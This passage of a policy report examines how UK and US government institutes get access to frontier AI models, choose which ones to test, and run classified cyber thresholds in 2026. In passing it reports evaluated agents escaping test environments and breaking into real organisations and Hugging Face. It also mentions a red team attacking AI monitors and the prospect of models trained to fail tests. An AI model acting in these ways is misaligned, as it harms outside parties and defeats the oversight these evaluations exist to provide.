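Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. They suggest the lowest level for minor updates and the highest for models that are much more capable than earlier ones or whose release depends on the result. One kind of access can partly make up for a lack of another. For example, log-probabilities let evaluators reach a firm result from fewer samples when time is short. But a complete description of the training data will not expose a backdoor that only white-box methods can find. The paper is a synthesis of earlier research and expert opinion. Nobody seems to have tested one frontier model at all three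 levels and compared the findings, so it is clearer that more access improves evaluations than by how much.

### The security risks of deeper access

Developers have a legitimate reason to limit access, because deeper access makes a test more informative but also makes a leak more harmful. A model without refusals will help a dishonest evaluator plan a cyberattack. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. A record of successful jailbreaks is useful to anyone who wants to misuse the released version. Evaluators who work for several companies may also carry one company's methods to another.

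Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers into seven kinds: model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, safety bypass, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists after it should have ended. They match these against six types of evaluator access, because evaluators who can only query a model call for different precautions from those who can modify its weights. The proposed controls are familiar from other security work, such as giving each person the least access they need and setting an end date for that access.

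The framework has limits as a guide to government testing. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, had Google's support, and covers private evaluators while explicitly excluding government regulators. State institutes can use vetted staff and classified premises, which most private evaluators cannot, but they are also obvious targets for foreign intelligence services. None of the seven categories covers a model leaving the test environment on its own, which UK AISI had to deal with in 2026 after its agents acted against real organisations.

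Researchers don't agree on what each access level includes. Hurel and colleagues use the three levels from Charnock and colleagues, but place a model's raw written reasoning at the middle level, while Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box access, the lowest level. A developer and an institute could therefore both agree to "level one" access and still disagree about whether the testers may read the model's reasoning.

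Charnock and colleagues believe that developers can probably manage most of the security risk. A developer can let evaluators study a model's internals through a controlled interface while the weights stay on its servers, or invite them to work under supervision on its premises. OpenAI has begun to offer similar access to private organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements it announced in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, the assessors will see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, and will talk to the staff responsible. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. This access is much deeper than anything in the published terms of the government agreements, so security concerns do not always rule out deep access. But OpenAI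 chose the four organisations, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

### The autumn 2026 dispute over UK access

In June 2026, two months after UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the US government cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Engadget reported that Anthropic cut off all users to ensure it complied. The restriction was temporary. To end it, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

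Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI when it launched the model on 1 September. De Zoete confirmed this by letter, and Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model. It said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. According to ITPro, this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model.

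The reason is less certain. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model, and that unnamed British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. The Cabinet Office avoided the question and told ITPro that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. OpenAI was therefore still sharing its most powerful model in the same fortnight that Anthropic withheld one.

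A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House, through the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the claim to two anonymous officials. A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been policy for "every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and the White House did not respond to either outlet.

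The request very probably happened, since officials of both governments described it and nobody denied it. No report gives its date, so it may have come before Mythos 5.1 and caused Anthropic's decision, or it may have come afterwards. The claim that it applied to every frontier model is consistent with the British test of GPT-6 Astra only if American evaluators had already examined Astra, which is possible but unconfirmed. ITPro linked the request to the models that the two companies launched on 22 September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Politico had reported a request from the White House, and it is unconfirmed whether the companies withheld those three models.

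On 12 October Narayan, the AI minister, announced that UK AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. He said that Britain had worked closely with the US government to secure this, and he credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. The Telegraph, which broke the story, wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) describes it as the reversal of an American policy. British ministers did not describe it that way because, as The Indian Express observed, they had never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. No named American official appears to have confirmed the reversal.

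The evidence for restored access was thin at first. Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology could not assume any arrangement was permanent. Better evidence came in December, when the Zero Energy results showed that UK AISI had worked with GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, with its safeguards disabled. The institute has not published a comparable result for a new Anthropic model. The Jakarta Post reported that it plans to run Zero Energy on other companies' models. It is not publicly known whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

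### Who chooses first

The dispute showed that UK AISI chooses after the developer and, in some cases, the developer's home government. The developer decides what to offer, and its government may then decide who gets it and in what order. UK AISI can rank only the models that remain, and its larger budget did not help it in September.

The American case for going first is reasonable, but it delays whoever goes second. A model that can break into well-defended networks is dangerous to share before its own country has fixed the weaknesses it can find, and each additional organisation that holds an unguarded version is another place it could escape from. However, if American officials used the full 30 days of early access that Trump's June order envisages, and UK AISI then took the 20 business days that the EU code recommends, the two tests would need about 58 days before launch. A developer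 unwilling to wait that long would probably cut the second test. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time, as they did with OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

CAISI is in a stronger position because its own government can restrict exports. The administration's pressure on Meta and the early access that Anthropic offered in June suggest that American developers may face consequences for refusing a voluntary request. Even so, Meta launched Muse Spark without an agreement and was still negotiating more than two months later.

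UK AISI has to attract developers by being useful to them. It gives them expert testing, and its approval may carry weight with customers because it does not sell services to developers. That is probably why Microsoft signed with Britain without being obliged to. Companies have the least incentive to sign when they expect bad results or when their government considers the model too sensitive to share, though those are the models an institute would most want to see.

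## How the UK institute ranks models and picks the moment to test

UK AISI gives priority to the models it expects to be most dangerous, judging mainly by signs of a model's general capability and by how many people will be able to use it. The institute has published only an outline of this rule, and can apply the rule only to models it can access.

### The published criteria

The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published its criteria on 9 February 2024, when it had about two dozen researchers. It acknowledged that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It would select models by estimating the risk that a system had harmful capabilities, using proxies such as training compute, and would also consider how easily people would be able to get and use the system. It intended to develop more rigorous estimates over time.

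The criteria cover both models that anyone can download and models available only through a company's own service. They include general-purpose models and narrow ones that could cause harm in a single field, such as biology. The institute stressed that it does not declare any system "safe", so testing does not give a model official clearance, nor are the models it chose not to test necessarily low-risk.

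Accessibility matters because a dangerous capability can do more harm when more people can use it. Suppose the institute thinks model A has a 40% chance of being able to plan a serious cyberattack, and the developer will offer it to 50 vetted organisations. Model B has only a 5% chance, but anyone will be able to download it and remove its safeguards. The institute would put A first if it ranked by capability, but may put B first if it ranked by likely misuse.

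The institute has not published how it weighs capability against accessibility, but one of its choices suggests that high capability can be enough. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview while Anthropic had limited the model to selected users, according to Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses*. Ministers then told business leaders that the institute had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any before it.

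### Estimating risk before a test

The institute has to rank a model before it has any results for it. The fullest public account of how it does this is the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from October 2024. In its first year the institute concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing models in general-purpose ability. One way to identify them, it wrote, is to use scaling laws, the observed relationship between a model's training compute and its capabilities. Researchers often write such a law as

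prediction error ≈ E + a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to smaller training runs. If b is 0.05, a model trained with ten times the compute has about 11% less removable error. Models that predict text better tend to do better on many tasks, so a much larger training run is a reason to expect a more capable model. The formula gives no forecast of a particular skill, such as finding flaws in banking software.

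Companies do not tell the institute how they trained their top models, so it probably has to estimate C from outside or rely on what a developer chooses to disclose.

Past results offer another basis for a forecast. In its 2024 criteria document, the institute reported that the models it tried on 101 microbiology questions improved from about 5% correct to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In December 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. If the best model can complete tasks that take an expert H₀ hours, the forecast for a model that arrives t months later is

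H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where d is the doubling time in months. From a starting point of one hour, a model released eight months later should manage two-hour tasks if d is eight, and four-hour tasks if d is four. The forecast is only as good as the estimate of d, and d has been changing. By May 2026 the AI Security Institute had found that the doubling rate had become faster and that recent models exceeded its earlier trends.

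These forecasts are uncertain, and a recent one was wrong. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two OpenAI models did, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. This was only one prediction about one test, and the institute may have misjudged the difficulty of the network as well as the ability of the models. Still, the forecasters had built the test themselves and had more experience of frontier models than almost anyone outside the companies. If an institute used such forecasts to decide which models to skip, it could easily skip one it should have tested.

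### Systems the method can miss

The institute admitted in its October 2024 post that the compute proxy "is not perfect and could miss other systems that may pose risk". It did not list those systems, but its later research points to several.

A model can become more capable without any more training. Developers and users can let it work longer on each problem, which changes what it can do, as the institute's research on token caps showed. They can also add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, manages its files or prompts it again after a mistake. The AI Security Institute's Trends Report found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised models' average success rate on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering tasks, by almost 40% over a minimal setup. That advantage had narrowed in the institute's most recent tests, though the institute could not tell whether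 this would last.

Narrow models are another likely gap. The 2024 criteria include them, but a search for systems that match the best general-purpose models will not find a small model that is good only at designing proteins. In October 2026 the institute reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, although further training could undo it. But it has not published a method for ranking narrow models against large language models.

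### Before release, after release and in between

Only tests done before release can change the version customers first receive. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit these tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. But they want the institute to rely on them less, because it cannot compel companies to share models and it lost access for 17 days in the autumn. They want it to do more of its other work, such as helping private British evaluators to grow. Running fewer pre-deployment tests would free staff for this, but the institute would find more weaknesses only after users had the model.

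Testing after release lets the institute see how a model performs in ordinary use and gives it a baseline for judging the next one. Evaluators can identify a jump in capability only if they have run older models on the same tests, so the institute periodically runs its automated tests on publicly available systems.

In its October 2024 post, the institute described a more sophisticated approach that it had not yet adopted, which was to test at intervals over a model's whole life, whenever risk might have risen enough to matter. It suggested three kinds of trigger:

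- A model beats the previous best on general capability benchmarks, either during training or after deployment.
- The developer changes the system significantly after release, for example by updating the model, connecting it to web search or other software, lengthening the text it can handle at once, or letting customers fine-tune it.
- Somebody else makes a discovery that changes what the model can do, such as a new agent framework or a new way around safeguards.

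The institute can watch for outside discoveries and new product features itself, but it cannot see benchmark scores from the middle of a training run unless the developer shares them. A developer may also update a released model without announcing it. A system that triggers tests when such events occur would therefore need companies to report the events as well as supply models. The institute has not published how large a rise in capability would trigger a new test.

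In the same post, the institute describes its pilot scheme for choosing how deeply to test a model. Every test begins with light, automated evaluations, which take a few days to run and one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If they show a relevant rise in capability over the previous best model, the institute moves to a standard test, which takes another one to two weeks. Staff tailor prompts and tools to the model and develop new attacks. A significant jump in capability, or a worrying finding at the standard level, leads to full expert attacks on the model and sometimes to studies with human volunteers, which can take several weeks.

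The scheme saves expert time for the models that seem to need it, but a light test can miss a capability, in which case nobody orders the deeper test that would have found it. The institute recognised this and called it an open scientific question how far light results can stand in for deeper ones. The three levels would also take a month or more to run one after another, and the institute had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is enough time to run the light tests but not to follow up a surprising result.

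To make better use of a short testing window, the institute prepares tests in advance and even drafts its report of results before the model arrives, so that staff can begin at once. It has also considered doing most of the testing on a "proxy" model, an earlier version that is available sooner and resembles the one the developer will release. It has not settled how similar the two would have to be.

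### Updates, cheaper variants and new tools

The institute has published no rule for how to treat a model that resembles one it has already tested. Developers release many such models, and the institute can run perhaps a dozen full tests a year, so it cannot fully test each one.

The version number is a poor guide to whether a minor update needs a test. The median run on Zero Energy fell from 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra to about 15 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two and a half months later. Engadget put the cost of the shorter run at $168. A record of passes and failures would show no difference between the two models, so an evaluator would have to look at speed and cost to see that the update had made an attack considerably easier.

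Light automated tests can screen updates, but small improvements are hard to detect. Suppose a model succeeds at a rate p and evaluators want to notice a change of size δ. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, they need roughly

n ≈ 16 × p(1−p) / δ²

attempts with each model. If the old model succeeds half the time, they need 400 attempts to detect a rise of ten percentage points and 1,600 to detect a rise of five. With 100 tasks and ten attempts at each, they would miss the five-point rise about four times in ten. (The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Ten attempts at the same task are not, so the real figures will differ.) Five such updates in a row could add 25 points without any one of them standing out. The institute can avoid this by comparing each update with the last version it tested in depth, instead of with the version just before.

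Pre-deployment tests often use a checkpoint that is not quite final, so the results may not hold for the released model. A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saves at some stage of training. OpenAI stated that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a report by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber. If an early checkpoint can carry out an attack, the final model very probably can too, unless the developer deliberately removes the skill. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because later training may add the skill. Results about safeguards or a model's willingness to deceive are less reliable guides to the final model, whether good or bad, because the last stages of training often aim to change those things.

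A cheaper variant is usually less capable than the model it derives from, so a thorough test of the larger model gives a rough upper limit on the variant's skills. But the variant may have weaker safeguards and far more users, and accessibility is one of the institute's own criteria. Price also affects how dangerous it is. If an attacker can keep trying, the expected cost of one success is

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

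A model that always succeeds at $168 a run costs $168 per success, while a hypothetical variant that succeeds one time in ten at $10 a run costs $100 per success. This comparison matters only if failed attempts go unnoticed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported a warning from Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre that the Zero Energy results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

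New tools should prompt a new capability test because they can change what the same model can do. The institute's examples include web search, links to other software and fine-tuning access. New safeguards leave the model's underlying capabilities largely unchanged, so evaluators can keep their capability results and test only whether the safeguards work.

Wider access to a model also needs attention. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter protections than the version the institute tested, and it requires an extra security review before giving customers broader access to riskier cyber help. The published results therefore show what the model can do for someone who gets past those protections. If OpenAI opened the less restricted service to many more customers, the same model would become more accessible. The institute's examples of triggers don't cover this case, although the 2024 criteria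 imply that the model should then move up the ranking.

### What the institute has reported testing

The table lists the models from 2025 and 2026 that UK AISI names in the titles and summaries of its posts, the models in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and Gemini 4 Argon, which a minister named. The list is a minimum because the full posts may name other models and developers sometimes disclose tests themselves.

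| Developer | Model | Reported | Stage at which the institute tested it, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Opus 4.5 as a pre-release snapshot |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | During limited release |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | October 2026 | Named in the inquiry into the cyber-testing incident |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Around the end of April 2026 | |
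| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September and December 2026 | Before release; the December results came from a new test |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Pre-release version |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | As an older model on the new test |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Under evaluation in October; no results published |
| Chinese developers | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 | July 2026 | After release |

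Leaving out Gemini, nine of the 12 models come from Anthropic and OpenAI. This could reflect the institute's stated preference for the most capable systems, or the institute could be testing whatever its two longest-standing American partners supply. The record is not enough to tell which. Microsoft has had an agreement since May 2026, but the institute has not named a Microsoft model. Its list, which runs to 26 October, also omits Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI launched during the dispute over British access.

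The three Chinese models illustrate the accessibility criterion. They trailed the leading American models in cyber capability, but anyone can obtain them. The institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

The record supports the claim that the institute tests models before release, though the public usually learns the results later. The findings on GPT-6.2 Astra appeared two weeks after the model went on sale, although the developer may have had them in time to act.

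There is less sign of the periodic testing that the institute proposed in 2024. It did retest GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, but apparently because it had built a harder test, not because either model had changed. No title or summary describes a test that followed a new tool, a fine-tuning service or a routine update. The closest example of testing between launches is work from July 2026, in which the institute's Control Red Team attacked the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI systems. That work concerns internal deployment and can be done without waiting for a product launch.

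Reports that name a model give only a partial view of what the institute tested it for. Most of the 2026 reports that name one concern cyber capabilities. Chemistry and biology results appear mainly as combined trends, because the Trends Report was not meant to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". By the time of that report, the institute had studied more than 30 systems but had named only five in the titles and summaries of its posts. Outsiders cannot tell whether the institute skipped an unnamed model, tested it lightly, or tested it fully and kept the test private.

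### Whether anything has replaced the 2024 criteria

The February 2024 criteria still appear to be in force. UK AISI has announced no replacement and still lists the original post, with a summary that mentions "how we select models". But the institute now has several times as many researchers, has narrowed its remit to security risks and has gained experience of pre-deployment testing, which it had only just begun in early 2024.

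Later documents have added to the criteria without formally revising them. In the October 2024 post, the institute said it was looking for models at or beyond the existing frontier, and promised a "robust methodology" for identifying those that might bring a concerning jump in capability. It does not seem to have published one. The Trends Report of December 2025 covers language models that represent the frontier and are "most likely to be deployed in high-stakes applications", with open-source models included "where relevant". The 2024 criteria did not include the importance of the work a model is likely to do. The institute mentions it only in describing the sample for this report and has not adopted it as a general rule.

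In October 2026 the institute set out the technical practices it thinks frontier companies most urgently need. It is also preparing international standards for the G20 that could eventually specify which models need an outside check. 10 Downing Street has offered independent evaluations without saying which models the institute would test first.

The largest gap in the public record is how the institute ranks models. It has not published the weight it gives to compute or accessibility, the score at which a model qualifies for a test, or the names of the officials who decide. It has also not published a list of the models it considered and turned down, so outsiders cannot check whether it missed one that later proved dangerous. It has not disclosed which level of testing each model received.

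The institute keeps its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. That is a good reason to hide test questions, and perhaps also the exact score that leads to a deeper test, since a developer could train a model to stay just below it. It is a weaker reason to withhold the names of released models the institute has tested and the dates of those tests, because the developers already know both.

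## The classified cyber threshold in the United States

The United States once identified risky models by a public training-compute threshold. Under a June 2026 executive order, officials instead judge models by their ability to carry out cyberattacks, using a classified test and a classified threshold. Participation is officially voluntary, but the government has restricted two companies' models since the order.

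### The 2023 reporting duty

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on any model they trained, or planned to train, with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold was 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with one trillion parameters would reach 10²⁶ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. No publicly known model had used that much when Biden signed the order, so the requirement was aimed at the next generation of models.

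Companies above the compute limit had to report their training activities, how they protected them from theft, who held the model weights, and what their own red teams had found. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies did not have to allow outside testing. The limit used compute as a proxy for several dangers, including help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and models that evade human control.

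In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump took office. He rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. The compute limit was crude, but it let a developer work out before training began whether it had to report.

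### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software vulnerabilities. The order's section on frontier models is short and appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The threshold starts with a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. Three officials had 60 days to develop it: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA gathers foreign intelligence from communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, while CISA helps to defend civilian ones.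 The three officials had to consult the White House, through the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST.

The same officials had to settle the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order contains no score, list of skills or compute figure. The Director of the NSA makes the determination and must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Department of War. The department that houses CAISI had a say in designing the process, but NIST is not on this list, so the NSA Director need not consult the department on the determination.

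"Such a determination" could refer to the Director choosing the threshold or deciding that a particular model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects that one official then writes the standard and applies it, with nobody outside equipped to catch mistakes. That reading is probably right, since the order gives no other official the job of designating models.

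Officials had to design a voluntary framework through which a company can ask whether a model under development meets the definition. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". This period comes before the release to partners, although press accounts often describe it as 30 days before public release. If a company gave the government 30 days and its partners another 30, outsiders would have the finished model two months before the public launch. The order sets no minimum, so a company that offered three days would also comply.

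Trusted partners are organisations that the developer and the government choose together to get a covered model early. A model that finds software flaws can help both defenders and attackers, so early access gives defenders time to repair their systems first. Under another part of the order, officials should help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order gives no criteria for choosing partners and does not mention foreign governments. If UK AISI qualified as a partner, it would get access after the American government. That matches the White House's reported request for American tests to come before British ones, although nobody has confirmed that the request came from the framework.

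This section of the order does not authorise officials to require a licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would support it. Under a standard closing clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that disagrees with a designation, or is still waiting for an answer on launch day, cannot rely on the order in court.

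The Congressional Research Service pointed out that agencies must carry out the order with existing funds, and that the resources and roles for building the benchmark were unclear.

### The framework completed in August

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework had met its 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials presented the finished framework to companies at the White House. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present.

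Reports differ on how many companies took part. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports more than ten. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework. There was more than one meeting that day, which may explain the difference.

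According to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026), the companies left without a copy because officials did not let attendees scan or photograph the document, so the industry has been working largely from memory. The public knows even less, as the table shows.

| Part of the scheme | Status | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | Classified by the order | They assess advanced cyber capabilities |
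| Threshold | Classified; officials share it "as appropriate" | Nothing about its level |
| Framework | Unclassified but unpublished | Anonymous accounts of the briefing |
| Participating companies | Undisclosed | Some of those that attended the briefing |
| Trusted partners | Undisclosed | The aim of protecting critical infrastructure |
| Models above the threshold | Undisclosed | No official announcement of any designation |

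On 4 August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave the fullest account of the contents, citing several people briefed on the meetings. It described a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks, though neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. A month later, a person involved told Axios that the definition in effect told companies they would know such a model when they were building one.

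This differs from the order, which mentions only cyber capability and does not distinguish between closed and open models. The reported wording might cover a closed model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it would not cover an open-weight model that could break into a bank. Companies could use this looser definition to decide when to contact the government, which could then use the classified benchmark to decide whether the model is covered. That is a guess, because nobody has published the passage that would connect the two definitions.

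The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released, Axios reported. Officials told companies at the briefing that they were considering adding open models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), a report for the conservative Daily Signal that cites sources familiar with the meeting. Chinese developers would have been unlikely to volunteer even if the framework had covered open models. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework was a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" and that the administration was handling restrictions on Chinese models separately.

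Officials reportedly asked for versions as close to launch as possible, not early checkpoints. Under the reported terms, companies would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it, and employees would have limited access for the 30 days. Nolan takes "employees" to include the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would briefly restrict internal deployment, which most rules for released models do not cover. Officials from across the administration would carry out the review. 高 reported that no single department or official was in charge, and that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were leading the work jointly.

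### Developments since August

The framework was still secret on 10 September, five weeks after the briefing, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on 13 October, according to Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026). There is no sign that the White House has published it since.

According to Axios, companies in September still had no answers about how to approach the government, who would review the models or how to define a covered model. The final version had no process for companies to report real-world incidents publicly, an omission that stood out after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them in July. A White House official told Axios that the administration was still working with industry on implementation.

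The NSA has taken a leading role. In late August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies in the programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). If the agency got that access, the threshold would no longer determine which models it saw, though it could still determine which ones went to trusted partners first.

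On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the controls are meant to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, a wider range than the order's benchmark. The companies are supposed to hire the auditor by the end of December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). No published term of the accord changes the NSA's threshold. Companies choose their own auditors, so the accord adds private scrutiny without giving government testers access to more models.

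### Can a developer refuse?

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Mythos 5, which was available to selected customers, and Fable 5, the public version of the same model. The department was concerned that people could get around the models' safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. Anthropic responded to the export rule by disabling both models for everyone, so Americans lost access too.

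The restriction did not come from the new threshold, which officials had not yet set. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" and wrote that Amazon's report of a way past the safeguards had apparently prompted it, without a formal test or agreed limit. Transformer also objected to using export law on a model that customers already had. The government said it was concerned about safeguards, but the order's benchmark assesses capability. A capability test might have put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the same class, because they are versions of one model, but it would not have shown whether Fable 5's filters were good enough for a public release.

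Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models as a limited preview, which it said the government had requested. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for wide release, and the models launched the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

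OpenAI's statements establish that it restricted the launch because the government asked it to, but how closely officials controlled the list of early users is less clear. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the participants' names with the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the participants as entities vetted by the federal government, and 高 reports that officials approved access one user at a time. This last claim is plausible but unconfirmed, because it rests on press accounts.

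The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues from these events that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The centre is a think tank close to the Democratic Party, and its article accuses Trump of a pattern of retaliation against his enemies. But it also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. On the right, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Fortune that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, described it as a system of soft compliance in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

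A company's choice can be put as a comparison of costs. It gains by submitting a model if

c < (p₀ − p₁) × L

where c is the cost of the early review, L is the cost of having to withdraw a model after release, p₀ is the chance of a forced withdrawal if the company skips the review, and p₁ is the chance if it takes part. If a withdrawal would cost ten times as much as a review, the review pays for itself once it cuts the risk by more than ten percentage points. Before 12 June a company could treat p₀ as close to zero. Afterwards it could not, even though the order had not changed. The value of p₁ is also uncertain, because Anthropic's long-standing agreement with CAISI did not prevent the restriction.

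The order does not legally require companies to join the framework, and nobody has reported a penalty for declining. A company with an ordinary model can probably decline without consequences. Refusing would be risky for a company with a model that officials consider dangerous, because the Commerce Department has shown that it will use export controls and the company cannot find out the threshold in advance. Companies may also have their own reasons to join. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both complained of inconsistent reviews and hoped the framework would make them more predictable. Google, which had faced no such restriction, said in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

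### The case for secrecy and the objections

There is a good case for classifying the test itself. As with UK AISI's confidential methods, secrecy makes the result harder to manipulate, and here a developer might train a model to fail the test to avoid designation. A realistic cyber test may also reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about and which attacks it fears most. Keeping the threshold secret also makes manipulation harder.

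The case for keeping the whole framework secret is weaker. Mitchell reports that defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and said the document was still evolving. A White House official told Axios that the government need not broadcast something merely because it is unclassified. But officials had already shown the document to staff from at least half a dozen companies, and several of them described it within hours to reporters, whose stories foreign governments can read. The secrecy still protects the exact wording, which developers who were not shown the document would need.

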